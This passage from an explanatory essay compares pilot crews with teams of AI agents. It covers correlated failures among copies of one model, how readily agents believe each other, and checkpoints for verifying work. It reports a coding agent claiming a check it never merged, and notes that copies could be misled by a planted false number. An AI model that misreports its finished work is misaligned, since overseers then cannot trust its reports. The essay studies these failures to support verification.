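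The best evidence would be a long record of work with many different teams, because luck with teammates can distort a short record, as the robots' pick-up games showed. If a developer updates an agent every few months, the agent might never build up such a record unless the developer tests each new version with a standard set of unfamiliar partners before releasing it.

### How readily people and agents believe an agent

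In the drone and Hanabi experiments, how highly people rated a partner didn't match how well their team did. Drone teams who were told that their pilot was prone to mistakes did no better, so a general warning doesn't seem to solve this. People can know that a teammate sometimes makes mistakes without knowing when to check.

Agents can be very ready to believe what they read. In the shared-notes experiment, the copies of GPT-6 Astra typically used a number they hadn't written without knowing where it came from. This worked only because the numbers were correct. If somebody had planted a false one, the copies could have reached a wrong answer the same way.

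Other agents rely on their partners too little. Khatua and colleagues tested pairs of coding agents, which often failed because one agent ignored its partner's plan. So agents can err by giving a message too little weight as well as too much.

### Copies and shared mistakes

Having a second pilot makes flying safer because both are unlikely to fail at once. ICAO's manual works through the numbers. Suppose a pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million hours of flying. Only about a tenth of flight time is critical, and in a critical period the other pilot should fail to rescue the flight only once in 100 cases. The risk of a fatal accident from this cause is then

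$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

per hour, a thousand times lower than if the pilot were alone. But this works only if the second pilot is well. In two surveys of airline pilots, stomach and bowel trouble accounted for about 75% of incapacitations in flight, and two pilots who eat the same bad dinner may both fall ill. ICAO therefore recommends that they eat different meals.

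Copies of one AI model have something like this problem all the time, because they had the same training. Suppose that an agent misses a certain kind of mistake with probability $p$, and a second agent checks its work. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures, the chance that both miss the mistake is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If two agents each miss a problem with probability $p = 0.1$ and their failures are unrelated, both miss it 1% of the time. If the correlation between their failures is $\rho = 0.5$, both miss it 5.5% of the time. If they always fail together, both miss it 10% of the time, so the second agent doesn't reduce the risk.

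The coding and maze experiments don't show how large this correlation is. It is probably below 1, since copies don't always behave alike, as the two Grok 3 agents in the maze showed. But a team may not know that it is using copies. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues documented in 2026 run on models from three families, so two agents with different names and owners may have the same weaknesses. If both approve a piece of work, that is weaker evidence that the work is sound than approval from two people who trained separately.

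Review by a teammate running on the same model still has some value. In the software projects that Du and colleagues studied, rules about reviewing and testing improved the results of teams whose members all ran on the same model. Some of that gain may have come from the tests, which don't depend on a second agent's opinion. Running a program can reveal a crash even if every copy of the model approved the code.

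### Reports of finished work

An agent may also report that it has done something it hasn't, like the coding agent whose promised check was missing from the merged code. People make false reports too, which is why pilots answer a checklist with the switch's actual position. Either pilot can easily verify the other's answer because both can see most of the controls. The coding agents in January couldn't see each other's work, so they couldn't verify a partner's report. By May, agents could fetch each other's code, which makes verification possible but doesn't ensure that it happens.

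### Rely, but check at these points

A team can't check everything a new member does, or it would gain little from having one. A reasonable rule is to rely on a newcomer for work that its role and tests cover, but to check at four points:

- **Before the first important job.** Give the newcomer a small job of the same kind, where failure would cost little.
- **At points agreed in advance.** Decide what must be true by then, and what the team will do if it isn't.
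- **When a reply is missing or doesn't fit.** Ask again, or act at once if the problem is serious.
- **Before building on work that a teammate says is finished.** Look at the work or test it, and don't rely on the report.

The evidence for these checks varies. The Israeli soldiers used small tests, but nobody measured whether soldiers who used them chose better partners. The third check has the best support from human teams, because pilots in the 1984 study almost always took over from a captain who had stopped responding properly. The broken promises in the coding experiments are a strong reason for the fourth check, although they don't show how much checking would have raised the pass rate.

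Airlines already use the second. At set heights during an approach, such as 500 feet, the pilots should abandon the landing if the aircraft's speed or rate of descent is outside fixed limits. This gives the first officer a definite moment to speak up, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. In the accidents that the NTSB reviewed, captains failed eight times to abandon an approach that was outside the limits, and in two accidents the captain continued past more than one of these points. Software can be stricter with agents. In some of the teams that Du and colleagues studied, it refused any change that hadn't passed its tests.
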